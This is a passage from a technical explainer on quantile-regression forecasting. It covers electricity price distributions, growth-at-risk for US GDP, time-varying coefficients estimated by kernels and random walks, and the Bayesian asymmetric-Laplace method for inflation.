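where the b functions are splines, as at Klim, and L is the predicted electricity demand in the whole market. Adding predicted wind power did not improve the forecasts, presumably because the point forecast already uses it. Jónsson and colleagues fit this model at 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95.

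### A memory length for each quantile

At Klim, every quantile used up to 300 observations per bin, but Jónsson and colleagues let this number vary by quantile level. They divide the hours into three bins by predicted price, with edges at 240 and 312 kroner, the quartiles in the first year. For each level, they try bin sizes in steps of 200, then search around the best one in steps of 50 and finally 10. They keep the size with the lowest pinball loss, using the last 20% of the first year to guard against overfitting.

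The table shows some of their choices. The numbers of days are based on the assumption that each outer bin contains a quarter of all hours and the middle bin contains half.

| Quantile level | Observations per bin | Days covered, outer bins | Days covered, middle bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,710 | 285 | 143 |
| 0.15 | 2,000 | 333 | 167 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 33 | 17 |
| 0.35 | 210 | 35 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 760 | 127 | 63 |
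| 0.80 | 550 | 92 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 1,280 | 213 | 107 |

The outer quantiles need the most data, as expected, because their sampling error is larger. Jónsson and colleagues attribute the fairly long memory near the median to the point forecast, which already accounts for most changes there. They think the memories on either side of the median are shorter because those quantiles change faster.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The memory drops from 2,000 observations to 200 between the 0.15 and 0.20 levels, although these neighboring quantiles should change at similar rates. The dip above the median is slight. More likely, the loss barely depended on the bin size at some levels, so the selected size was a matter of chance, especially as the last 20% of the year is only about 75 days. The largest sizes also lie outside the range of the published search, which for three bins could not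 have gone beyond 1,390, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

Neighbouring quantiles with such different memories are also more likely to cross. De Rossi and Harvey suggested a compromise for inflation, making the setting a simple function of τ, which would probably suit these prices too.

### Exponential tails

Beyond the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles, Jónsson and colleagues stop estimating quantiles separately and assume a shape. When an error exceeds its 0.95-quantile, the amount by which it does so follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. Since 5% of errors exceed this quantile,

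P(ε > Q_0.95 + x) = 0.05e^(−λx) for x ≥ 0.

Setting this probability to 1 − τ and solving for x gives every higher quantile:

Q_τ = Q_0.95 + (1/λ) ln(0.05/(1 − τ)).

The estimate of 1/λ is the average exceedance. The lower tail works the same way in the other direction, with its own rate.

Suppose the 0.95-quantile of the forecast error is 100 kroner, and past errors above that quantile exceeded it by 60 kroner on average. The 0.99-quantile of the error is then 100 + 60 ln 5, or about 197 kroner.

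| Quantile level | Error | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 197 | 497 |
| 0.995 | 238 | 538 |
| 0.999 | 335 | 635 |

The whole tail needs just one parameter, which matters because a year of hourly data has only about 440 errors above the 0.95-quantile. But the exponential shape is a strong assumption, because it implies that errors above any higher threshold also exceed that threshold by 60 kroner on average. If the average excess is larger at higher thresholds, the model will underestimate the most extreme quantiles. Jónsson and colleagues mention the Pareto and Weibull distributions as alternatives. The rate is also the same at every hour and every predicted price, so the tail shifts with the 0.95-quantile but its length stays fixed. With more data, Jónsson and colleagues would have let the rate vary by hour of the day, but one year provides fewer than 20 exceedances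 for each hour.

Jónsson and colleagues tested each tail separately against the historical distribution. In the test years, the exponential model had a slightly lower CRPS for the lower tail, at 22.1 against 22.5. It had a higher CRPS for the upper tail, at 12.9 against 12.2, even though it was meant to describe price spikes. The historical distribution had an unfair advantage because it was calculated from all three years, including prices from after each forecast.

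The reason may be that the estimate of λ gives all past exceedances equal weight. The CRPS for the upper tail was 27.6 in the first year, more than twice as high as in the test years, so large positive errors had apparently become smaller or rarer. Equal weighting would then have kept the forecast tail too long. Jónsson and colleagues suggest testing a limited memory for the tails once more data are available.

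### Similar scores but different calibration

The main competitors are ARCH and GARCH models like those for stock returns (ARCH leaves out the term that carries over the previous variance). They put a normal distribution around the same point forecast and let its variance depend on recent squared errors, the predicted price and, in some versions, the predicted demand. Their coefficients also change over time, so the comparison is mainly between a flexible distribution and a normal one. The table shows the average CRPS in the test years, in kroner per megawatt-hour.

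| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Historical distribution of prices | 54.52 |
| Normal, with smoothed mean and variance of recent prices | 45.41 |
| GARCH with predicted price | 23.24 |
| GARCH with predicted price and demand | 23.16 |
| ARCH with predicted price and demand | 22.97 |
| Quantile regression with exponential tails | 23.06 |

The first two forecasts do not use the point forecast, so their high scores mostly show how much the point forecast helps. The other four forecasts score within about 1% of each other, with the ARCH model slightly better than the quantile model. Jónsson and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences are significant.

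The models differ much more clearly in calibration. Jónsson and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 25 quantile levels, with consistency bars that allow for correlation over time. They could not reject the quantile model at any level, even at 10% significance. They rejected the ARCH model, the best Gaussian model by CRPS, at 9 of the 25 levels at 5% significance and at 8 levels at 1%. The GARCH models did worse. In all of them, the forecast quantiles were too far from the median in the centre of the distribution and not far enough in the tails, because the actual errors have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution.

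A forecast distribution with the wrong shape can have only a slightly higher CRPS than the true one. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side of zero, and a forecaster issues a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. The expected CRPS is only 1% higher than for the true distribution. However, 81% of outcomes fall below the forecast upper quartile instead of 75%, and 1.3% exceed the forecast 0.995-quantile instead of 0.5%. Someone who only wants a low average score can ignore this, but a trader who sets aside money for a loss expected once in 200 hours would face it more than twice as often.

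The ARCH model's score also depends on a very short memory. Each hour of the day has its own coefficients, and the model's discount rate for old data gives it an effective memory of about ten days, compared with more than 200 days for the GARCH models. Jónsson and colleagues call this discount rate suspiciously low.

### Drift during the test

The quantile model is well calibrated only on average over the two test years. Its PIT values are nearly uniform over the whole period, but their mean drifts slowly, so prices tended to fall in the upper part of the forecast distributions in some periods and in the lower part in others. The Gaussian models show the same drift, and a likely cause is the changing bias of the point forecast that all the models use. Jónsson and colleagues suggest adding a term that responds to recent errors.

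The drift also makes the calibration test easier to pass, because stronger correlation between PIT values widens the consistency bars. This does not explain the difference between the models, since the Gaussian models had similarly correlated PIT values and still failed the test.

A second fault comes from the fixed bin edges. Prices were higher in the test years than in the first year, so the bin for low predicted prices received new observations less often and the bin for high ones more often. For predictions below 267 kroner, the CRPS rose from 21.5 in the first year to 36.6 in the test years, while for predictions above 381 kroner it fell from 47.9 to 24.2. Jónsson and colleagues attribute part of this to the bins updating at different rates. They mention that the edges could be moved over time, but they did not try it.

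### Averaging several forecasts

A model built around one point forecast inherits that forecast's faults. At about the same time, Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron proposed quantile regression averaging, or QRA, which uses several point forecasts as the predictors:

Q_τ(y) = w₁(τ)f₁ + … + w_M(τ)f_M.

Here y is the price, f₁ to f_M are forecasts from M different models, and the weights minimise the pinball loss. Some versions add a constant. At τ = 0.5 the weights minimise the absolute error of the combined forecast. At other quantile levels the weights differ, so a model that is poor at predicting typical prices can still help to predict high ones.

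Suppose two forecasts have weights of 0.9 and −0.1 at the 0.05 level, 0.5 and 0.5 at the median, and 0.1 and 1.1 at the 0.95 level.

| First forecast | Second forecast | 0.05-quantile | Median | 0.95-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the second forecast is higher, the interval widens, which is sensible if this has usually happened before volatile days. But when the first is higher by the same amount, the interval shrinks to a single point, and with a slightly larger gap the quantiles would cross. A linear combination of the two forecasts cannot widen the interval in both cases.

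Forecasters usually re-estimate the weights on a moving window, so these coefficients also vary over time. In *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, Weron (2015) calibrated six point-forecasting models on seven months of Nord Pool data, calibrated the quantile regression on the next four weeks and evaluated it on the following 26 weeks. If each hour of the day has its own regression, four weeks provide only 28 observations for estimating six weights, and at most one observation can lie below the fitted 0.05-quantile. A few extreme prices then determine the outer quantiles.

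Larger pools of forecasts make this problem worse, especially if the forecasts are similar. In *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron therefore summarise a large pool by a few common factors and use those as the predictors. On British prices, the interval score for 90% intervals fell from 27.66 with a single autoregressive model to 25.40 with ordinary QRA and 25.11 with the factors, so most of the benefit came from averaging. The 90% intervals still contained only 86.8% of prices.

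### The 2014 forecasting competition

QRA became widely known through the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014, which had separate tracks for electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power. The organisers, Hong, Pinson and colleagues, report that it attracted 581 participants from 61 countries. All teams in the price track forecast the same data, and the organisers ranked them by pinball loss. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) note in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* that the top two teams used variants of QRA.

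This is better evidence than a comparison in which the inventors of a method choose its competitors. But the winners also differed from the other teams in their point forecasts and data preparation, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Pinball loss also doesn't show whether the intervals were calibrated, and poor calibration has been a recurring weakness of QRA. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a test on Nord Pool prices from 2013 in which QRA's 90% intervals contained only 80.9% of outcomes. In the same test, intervals from conformal prediction, which shifts the ends of an interval according to past forecast errors, contained between 89.5% and 90.3% of outcomes but were wider.

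### QRA and pretrained models

Newer competitors include neural networks pretrained on large collections of time series. In *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Moirai and ChronosX, on 2024 prices for Germany and Luxembourg. For QRA, they trained a small neural network called NHITS, generated several slightly different forecasts from it by random variation and used these as the predictors. They also tested a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one.

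The table shows the CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour. In the first column, the models learned from German prices and the calendar. In the second, they learned from 14 neighbouring price zones and 30 days of German data.

| Model | German data | Neighbouring zones |
|---|---|---|
| NHITS with QRA | 16.87 | 13.60 |
| Moirai | 14.22 | 16.59 |
| ChronosX | 13.86 | 13.64 |
| Normalizing flow | 24.23 | 19.97 |

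With German data alone, both pretrained models clearly beat QRA. With data from the neighbouring zones, QRA matched ChronosX, which has about 400 times as many parameters. QRA was the only method to benefit from data on demand and generation, which reduced its score on German data to 15.98. Lettner and colleagues ran each model only once and do not count differences below about 0.5 as meaningful.

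One of their simplest benchmarks uses the prices at the same hour on the last 28 days as the forecast distribution. Its CRPS of 19.90 was lower than that of every normalizing flow. The benchmark always used the latest month of prices, whereas the flows trained on German data alone had learned from prices up to 2022, including the energy crisis, and those trained on neighbouring zones from prices up to 2023. The QRA weights apparently also came from a single fit to 2023 data, so the test does not show how well QRA performs when forecasters keep updating it.

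Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, updated all their models over a much longer test, from 2021 to 2025, in Germany, Poland and Spain, but did not include QRA. Their strongest conventional model was a neural network, retrained daily, that predicts the parameters of a flexible distribution. Of nine pretrained models, only the three versions of TabPFN beat it in every country. The best version, TabPFN-3, reduced the CRPS by 12% to 15%.

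TabPFN was trained entirely on artificial data, and its weights stay fixed. For each forecast, it takes the latest 1,449 days of prices and predictors as input and infers the relation between them. It therefore also uses a moving window, but without estimating any coefficients. Despite TabPFN's lower CRPS, the conventional network earned more in all three countries in a simulation of battery trading when the trader set cautious price limits.

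### Price spikes in Britain

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts price spikes, because spikes are rare. In 2025 the British day-ahead price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour in only 52 of 8,759 hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan examined these hours separately, using forecasts that they updated throughout the year.

One of their three models applies QRA to three forecasts from the same regression, fitted to the last 364, 546 and 728 days. QRA can weight the three windows differently for each quantile, so they didn't have to choose a single window length. The second model is a recurrent neural network. The third is a quantile regression forest, which averages many decision trees and takes its quantiles from prices that occurred under similar conditions. They then used QRA again to combine the three models' quantile forecasts.

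| Forecast | Share of hours above £200 inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| QRA on three windows | 6% |
| Neural network | 12% |
| Neural network with conformal correction | 19% |
| Forest | 71% |
| QRA combination of all three | 65% |

The first model's intervals contained 89.3% of all prices, almost exactly the intended share, but only about three of the 52 spikes. The conformal correction helped little because it moved the interval by the same amount at every hour. The forest did best because it keeps past spikes in its distributions, though it cannot forecast a price above the highest one in its training data.

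These percentages can mislead because they cover only hours chosen by their outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated 0.95-quantile would be too low in about 438 hours of the year, and all 52 spikes could be among them. Over all hours, the combination's CRPS was £5.14, 21% lower than that of QRA on three windows. Combining only the network and the forest gave a 20% reduction and covered the same share of spikes. Adding the third model improved the centre of the distribution but not the tails.

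## Smoothly drifting coefficients for US output growth

Figures for US gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, are quarterly, while electricity prices are hourly. Forty-three years of GDP data contain 172 observations, and only eight or nine of them lie below a fitted 5% quantile. Most of those come from recessions, which central banks and finance ministries would most like to foresee.

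Growth at risk is the 5% quantile of future growth, given current conditions. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found in *Vulnerable Growth* that tight financial conditions lower the bottom quantiles of US growth much more than the top ones. The International Monetary Fund and other institutions now use the method to monitor risks.

### The growth-at-risk regression

Let y_{t+h} be average annualised GDP growth over the next h quarters, g_t current growth and f_t an index of financial conditions. The regression is

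Q_τ(y_{t+h}) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)g_t + β₂(τ)f_t.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago computes the index from 105 measures of money markets, debt and equity markets, and banking. It is positive when financial conditions are tighter than average. The coefficients vary across quantile levels but not over time, so the forecast distribution changes only when growth or financial conditions change.

In data from 1973 to 2015, the coefficient on financial conditions differed greatly between quantile levels, while the coefficient on current growth hardly did. As conditions tightened, the median fell and the distribution widened. Both changes lowered the lower quantiles, but they roughly cancelled out in the upper tail, so the 95% quantile stayed fairly stable.

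To turn the quantiles into a density, Adrian and colleagues fit a skewed t distribution each quarter. With z = (y − μ)/σ, its density is

f(y) = (2/σ) · t(z; ν) · T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1),

where t and T are the density and distribution function of a Student t distribution. The parameter μ sets the location, σ the scale, ν the heaviness of the tails and α the skewness. If α is zero, T equals one half everywhere and the ordinary t distribution remains. Adrian and colleagues choose the four parameters to match the fitted quantiles at the 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 levels as closely as possible. The resulting quantiles can't cross, and they extend beyond the outermost fitted levels, although nothing except the assumed shape determines them there.

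To test the model out of sample, Adrian and colleagues fitted it to data up to the end of 1992 and forecast one and four quarters ahead, then repeated both steps with one more quarter of data each time until 2015. The quantiles were almost the same as those fitted to the whole sample, even during the financial crisis of 2007–09, which was not in the data for the earlier fits. The forecast density at the actual outcome was often higher, and rarely lower, than that of a model with current growth alone. The PIT values were consistent with calibration in the lower part of the distribution but not in the centre.

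This test used revised GDP figures, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. The sample is also small for testing the tail, since only four or five of the 92 outcomes should fall below a calibrated 5% quantile.

### Asymmetric movements from symmetric distributions

Different coefficients in the two tails do not imply that the forecast distribution is skewed. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022) give a simple example in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*. Growth is normally distributed throughout, but when the economy slows, its mean falls from 0 to −2 and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The 5% quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, but the 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29.

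Each distribution in this example is symmetric, but if both situations are equally common, growth over the long run has a skewness of −0.69 because the low-growth periods are also the volatile ones. A histogram of past growth therefore can't show whether the forecast for a particular quarter should be skewed.

Adrian and colleagues had themselves fitted a model of this kind, with normal errors and a mean and log variance that are linear in the predictors. It reproduced the stable upper tail and the moving lower tail, and its out-of-sample density scores were only somewhat lower than those of the quantile method. In their skewed t distributions, most of the movement was in location and scale, while the skewness and tail parameters were relatively stable. Both sides accept that the lower tail moves more than the upper one, but they disagree about how much of this movement can be predicted and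 whether it requires more than a changing mean and variance.

### How much is predictable

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues used a harder benchmark than current growth alone in *When is Growth at Risk?* (2020). They summarised a large set of monthly economic and financial series in a global factor, and the remaining common movement of the financial series in a financial factor. They repeated the out-of-sample exercise up to 2019 with quantile regressions. Adding the financial factor left the density scores almost unchanged one quarter ahead and improved them very slightly four quarters ahead. None of the models gave noticeable warning of the 2008 recession.

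This is consistent with the finding that adding financial conditions to current growth improves forecasts. The global factor already includes the financial series, so the comparison measures only what those series add beyond their movement with the rest of the economy. A separate comparison for current-quarter growth used a factor without any financial series, and the financial data again helped only slightly.

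To measure the uncertainty directly, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues fitted a skewed t distribution whose location, scale and skewness depended on the factors. They could estimate only the mean precisely. The probability of a recession varied considerably, but almost entirely because the mean did. Expected growth in the worst 5% of cases hardly moved once they subtracted the mean. Results for twelve other countries were similar.

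A search over 43 US predictors found some evidence that volatility is predictable. When the gap between the yields on top-rated corporate bonds and government bonds rose by one standard deviation, volatility was 10% to 30% higher, though the data were also consistent with an effect close to zero.

Comparisons with volatility models support the same conclusion. Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, tested forecasts for 24 countries and found that GARCH models did about as well as quantile regression, and if anything slightly better. Carriero and colleagues used a vector autoregression with error variances that change over time. It predicts each of five variables, including the Chicago index, from the past values of all five. The model was about as accurate as quantile regression on pinball loss and a tail-weighted CRPS. A version that allowed skewed forecasts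 did no better for GDP growth, and tests on its forecast distributions were generally consistent with symmetry.

There is some evidence on the other side, though less of it. Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, let the parameters of the distribution respond to each new observation, as in the score-driven models of stock returns. They find negative skewness ahead of and during recessions and positive skewness in expansions, and their forecasts improve on standard benchmarks. In early 2020, financial data also gave Plagborg-Møller and colleagues an earlier signal that the growth distribution was shifting down, though no model came close to predicting the size of the COVID-19 collapse. Carriero and colleagues claim only that skewness doesn't seem to be a strong and regular feature of output growth forecasts, not that it is absent.

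A changing mean and variance seem to be enough for forecasting for now. The need to model skewness as well is hard to establish from one country's recessions, because skewness has to be estimated from the few observations in the tails. *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model* pools 11 advanced economies partly to obtain more tail observations.

Delle Monache and colleagues also find that downside risk in the US has risen substantially over 30 years, and they associate this rise with slower long-run growth. If the distribution can change slowly, the constant coefficients of the growth-at-risk regression may be wrong too.

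### Weighting observations by their distance in time

Kernel estimation lets the coefficients drift without a model of how they do so. To estimate β_s(τ), the coefficients at date s, the forecaster gives every observation a weight that declines with its distance from s. With T observations, the estimate is the vector a that, together with a slope vector b, minimises

Σ_t K((t − s)/(δT)) · ρ_τ(y_t − x_t′[a + b(t − s)/T]).

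The kernel K determines the weights, and the bandwidth δ is the share of the sample that the window covers on each side of s. A common choice is the Epanechnikov kernel, K(w) = ¾(1 − w²) for w between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. If the window extends ten years each way, an observation five years from s has 75% of the weight of one at s, and an observation nine years away has 19%. Repeating the calculation at each date gives the path of the coefficients.

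For a given date, this is still a linear quantile regression, with weights and twice as many predictors. The method assumes that the coefficients change smoothly, so a sudden break would appear as a gradual change across the window.

The slope b matters most at the end of the sample, where all the data come from earlier dates. Suppose a coefficient rises by 0.1 a year and the window is ten years wide. Without the slope, the estimate for the last date is a weighted average of past values that are 3.75 years old on average, so it is about 0.38 too low. The local line removes this lag. The slope matters less in the middle of the sample, because older and newer observations roughly balance.

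The drawback is a noisier estimate. Forecasts use the coefficients estimated at the last date. In large-sample theory, with the Epanechnikov kernel and the same bandwidth, the standard error there is about 2.7 times its value in the middle of the sample.

Choosing the bandwidth δ involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a rolling window. The bias grows with δ² and with the curvature of the coefficient path, while the variance is proportional to 1/(Tδ). Doubling the bandwidth quadruples the bias and reduces the standard error by about 30%. The total error is smallest when δ shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/5), so a sample 32 times as long needs a bandwidth half as large. This rule does not determine the constant of proportionality, which in practice matters more than the exponent.

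Kim (2007) estimated varying coefficients for quantiles with splines, and Cai and Xu used local polynomials to do so for time series. Wu and Zhou (2017) constructed confidence bands for the whole path of a time-varying quantile coefficient, which can be used to test whether the coefficient changes.

### Credit spreads and industrial production since 1919

*Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* (Gao, Liu and Peng, 2026) applied kernel estimation to 1,283 months of US data, from February 1919 to December 2025. It used industrial production instead of GDP, which has a much shorter monthly record. Its measure of financial conditions was the credit spread, the difference in yield between corporate bonds rated Baa by Moody's and safer ones rated Aaa. A wide spread means that riskier companies pay much more to borrow than safer ones.

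Their model for next month's growth has the same form as the growth-at-risk regression, but its coefficients drift over time. With constant coefficients, a spread that is one standard deviation (0.68 percentage points) wider changes the quantiles of annualised growth as follows.

| Quantile level | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7.45 | −9.98 to −4.93 |
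| 0.5 | −0.57 | −1.85 to 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 10.16 | 6.78 to 13.53 |

The changes are large because monthly production is volatile, with a standard deviation of 23 points at an annual rate. According to these estimates, a wide spread hardly affects the centre of the distribution but pushes both tails outwards. This looks more like a change in volatility than the one-sided risk that Adrian and colleagues found for GDP.

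The drifting coefficient at the 0.1 level is negative throughout the sample, especially in the 1920s and 1930s. At the 0.9 level, it is positive for part of the early sample but negative from the mid-1980s onwards, although the constant estimate is strongly positive. In recent decades, then, a wider spread has been associated with weaker growth across the distribution. A forecaster using the constant coefficients today would raise the upper quantile when the spread widened, whereas the recent estimates suggest lowering it.

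The date of the change is much less certain than the sign. Gao and colleagues set the bandwidth to 2.5T^(−1/4), which is 0.42 for this sample, so the window extends almost 45 years each way and the estimate for 1985 uses data from 1940 to 2025. The 1930s drop out of the window between about 1975 and 1985, and the upper coefficient turns negative towards the end of that period. The sign change may therefore come more from losing that exceptionally turbulent decade than from anything that happened in the 1980s.

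Gao and colleagues estimated the coefficients at each date using data from both before and after it. A forecaster in 1985 would have had only the earlier half of the 1985 window, and so a much noisier estimate. The study did not test any forecasts, so its results do not show whether drifting coefficients would have lowered the pinball loss in real time, compared with constant coefficients or an ordinary rolling window.

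### Why one-month quantiles can't be chained

Policymakers usually want forecasts for several quarters ahead. With a model for the mean, they can feed the one-step forecast back in to get the two-step forecast, and so on, but this does not work for quantiles.

Gao and colleagues show why with the process

y_t = y_{t−1}β_t(η_t),

where η_t is a random draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If y_{t−1} is positive and β_t is an increasing function, the τ-quantile of y_t is y_{t−1}β_t(τ). Two steps ahead, the outcome depends on the product of two random coefficients, and the quantile of a product is not the product of the quantiles.

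In the simplest case, β_t(η) = η at every date and the current value is 1. The table compares the chained forecasts with the correct ones.

| Quantile level | One step ahead | Chained, two steps | Correct, two steps | Actual level of the chained forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Chaining the 0.1-quantile assumes a bad outcome twice in a row, which happens less than one time in ten. The chained tails are therefore too extreme, and the error grows with the horizon. The same problem arises when shocks add instead of multiply. If growth has two independent normal shocks, each with standard deviation 1, chaining puts the 0.9-quantile of their sum at 2.56, but the correct value is 1.81.

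### Simulation or direct regression

One solution is to simulate. Koenker and Xiao (2006) proposed quantile autoregression, which describes a series by

y_t = θ₀(η_t) + θ₁(η_t)y_{t−1},

with η_t drawn as before. If the right-hand side increases with η_t, the τ-quantile of y_t is θ₀(τ) + θ₁(τ)y_{t−1}, so ordinary quantile regressions at many levels estimate the whole model. A forecaster can then draw a random level, calculate the next value from the coefficients at that level, draw a new level for the following step and continue to the desired horizon. After thousands of such paths, the quantiles of the final values are the forecast.

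Simulation produces consistent forecasts for all horizons from one model. But it requires quantiles that don't cross and coefficients at every quantile level, including the extreme ones. Errors in the one-step model also accumulate. With drifting coefficients, the forecaster has to assume how they will change over the forecast period as well.

The other solution is to regress the outcome h steps ahead directly on what is known today, as Adrian and colleagues do. This avoids chaining, but each horizon has its own regression, so the forecasts for different horizons may not be consistent with each other. The latest coefficients are also older, because a regression for growth over the next year can't use starting dates from the past year. Even if the one-step quantiles are exactly linear in the predictors, the quantiles further ahead usually aren't, so Gao and colleagues treat the direct regression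 as the best linear approximation. They also adjust its standard errors for the correlation between overlapping outcomes.

Their constant direct estimates give the change in average annualised growth over the horizon when the current spread rises by one standard deviation.

| Horizon | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −11.3 | −10.9 | −7.0 |
| 6 months | −4.9 | −4.2 | −2.3 |
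| 9 months | −9.6 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| 12 months | −13.9 | −5.4 | −7.6 |

The upper-tail coefficients are negative here, unlike in the one-month regression, but the two are not directly comparable. The direct regressions also include last month's spread, so their coefficients measure the effect of a spread that has just widened rather than one that was already wide. The upper-tail estimates are also very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval at three months runs from −34.6 to 20.6.

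With drifting coefficients, the three-month response was more negative in the lower tail than in the upper tail for much of the sample. Its median over time was −13.0 at the 0.1 level, −11.8 at the 0.5 level and −3.7 at the 0.9 level. At nine and twelve months the responses were closer together and their confidence intervals mostly overlapped. Gao and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is concentrated at short horizons. Even at three months, though, the lower tail responded only slightly more than the median, while the upper tail responded much less.

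The confidence intervals may be too narrow. In simulations with 1,000 observations, 95% intervals contained the true response in about 91% to 95% of cases. Those simulations used bandwidths of at most 1.25T^(−1/4). The multiplier in the US study was twice as large, and a wider window increases the bias that such intervals don't account for.

Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, use a compromise between chaining and full simulation. They estimate a separate vector autoregression for each quantile level, then run it forward with normally distributed shocks. Every step uses the coefficients for the same level, so the product example gives reason to doubt that the result is the correct quantile. In monthly data from 1975 to 2025, the forecasts still improved on standard models by 10% to 25% in the lower tail of oil prices, but models with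 changing volatility were better in the upper tail.

### Letting only the scale vary

A forecaster can instead keep the coefficients fixed and let only the scale of the errors change. A larger scale moves all the quantiles away from the centre in a volatility model such as GARCH, but it can have a quite different effect in a quantile regression.

Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2024), in *Bayesian Multivariate Quantile Regression with alternative Time-varying Volatility Specifications*, fit vector autoregressions for quantiles of energy prices. They assume errors with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, the same device that De Rossi and Harvey used to turn the pinball loss into a likelihood. For a single series with scale σ_t, the most likely coefficients minimise

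Σ_t [ρ_τ(y_t − x_t′β(τ))/σ_t + ln σ_t].

The τ-quantile of the error is zero whatever the scale, so for given coefficients the conditional quantile is x_t′β(τ), which does not depend on σ_t. The scale does affect the weight of each observation. An error of 4 in a month with scale 4 counts as much as an error of 1 in a month with scale 1, so turbulent periods have less influence on the coefficients. If the gap between quantiles should widen in turbulent periods, the predictors have to include an indicator of turbulence.

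Iacopini and colleagues let the scale follow either a GARCH process or a random process of its own. They forecast the prices of Brent crude oil, coal, gas and carbon emission permits one day and one week ahead. Both versions beat a model with constant scale, mainly in the tails, but neither was best for every price, quantile level and period. Iacopini and colleagues therefore combined the models with weights based on recent pinball loss. The weights changed considerably over time, especially in the tails, and at any date a single model had most of the weight.

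## Random-walk coefficients for inflation

An alternative to kernel estimation is to assume that the coefficients follow a process, usually a random walk, and estimate it together with the quantiles. Economists have applied this approach to inflation, whose risks have changed greatly since the Second World War. *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions* (Pfarrhofer, 2021) examines US consumer prices from 1948 to 2020. Most of the quarters with inflation in the top tenth came in the late 1970s and early 1980s. After Paul Volcker left the Federal Reserve in 1987, inflation was never in the top tenth but was sometimes in the bottom tenth, so the main risk had shifted from very high inflation to deflation.

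The model for the τ-quantile is

y_t = x_t′β_t(τ) + ε_t, with β_t(τ) = β_{t−1}(τ) + v_t.

Here y_t is inflation, x_t contains a constant and any predictors, and the error ε_t has a τ-quantile of zero. The steps v_t are normal with mean zero, and their variances determine how freely the coefficients move. If the variances are zero, the model is an ordinary quantile regression. If x_t contains only the constant, its coefficient is De Rossi and Harvey's hidden level from the section on stock returns. They looked for the single most likely path and chose the step size by cross-validation. The inflation studies are Bayesian, so they combine prior distributions for the paths, step sizes and other unknowns with the data to obtain posterior distributions.

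### A likelihood for the pinball loss

Bayesian estimation needs a likelihood, but quantile regression specifies only a loss. The usual solution is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which De Rossi and Harvey also used. Its full density is

f(ε) = (τ(1 − τ)/σ) exp(−ρ_τ(ε)/σ).

For a given scale σ, the likelihood is highest where the pinball loss is lowest. The probability below zero is τ, as the model requires. At τ = 0.9, the density declines nine times as fast above zero as below it.

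The density has a corner at zero, which makes it awkward to combine with normally distributed steps. Kozumi and Kobayashi showed in 2011 how to remove the corner by writing the error as a mixture of normal and exponential variables:

ε_t = θz_t + κ√(σz_t)·u_t, with θ = (1 − 2τ)/(τ(1 − τ)) and κ² = 2/(τ(1 − τ)).

Here u_t is standard normal and z_t is exponential with mean σ. If z_t were known, the error would simply be normal with mean θz_t and variance κ²σz_t. Moving its mean to the other side gives

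y_t − θz_t = x_t′β_t(τ) + a normal error with variance κ²σz_t.

The left-hand side is an artificial observation that depends linearly on the coefficients and has normal noise. The Kalman filter was designed for this setting. Because z_t is unknown, the method draws it at random along with the other unknowns.

### One cycle of the sampler

Gibbs sampling draws each group of unknowns from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After enough cycles, the draws behave like draws from the joint posterior distribution. Pfarrhofer repeats these steps:

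1. Draw the whole path of the coefficients, given the current z_t, the scale and the step variances.
2. Draw the step variances, given the path.
3. Draw a new z_t for every date, given the distance between the outcome and the quantile.
4. Draw the scale σ, which may also follow a random walk in logarithms.

The first 3,000 cycles only move the sampler away from its starting values. Pfarrhofer then keeps every third cycle of the next 9,000 and repeats the procedure for 19 quantile levels.

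The path is the hardest part, and the Kalman filter handles it as in the following example. Suppose the model for the 0.9-quantile has only an intercept, σ is 0.2, and the current path puts the quantile at 4% in a quarter when inflation was 5%. At τ = 0.9, θ is −8.9 and κ² is 22.2. With inflation 1 point above the quantile, the average of 1/z_t is 1/(τ(1 − τ)), or 11.1, so 0.09 is a representative value for z_t. The artificial observation is then 5 + 8.9 × 0.09 = 5.8, with a noise variance of 22.2 × 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.4.

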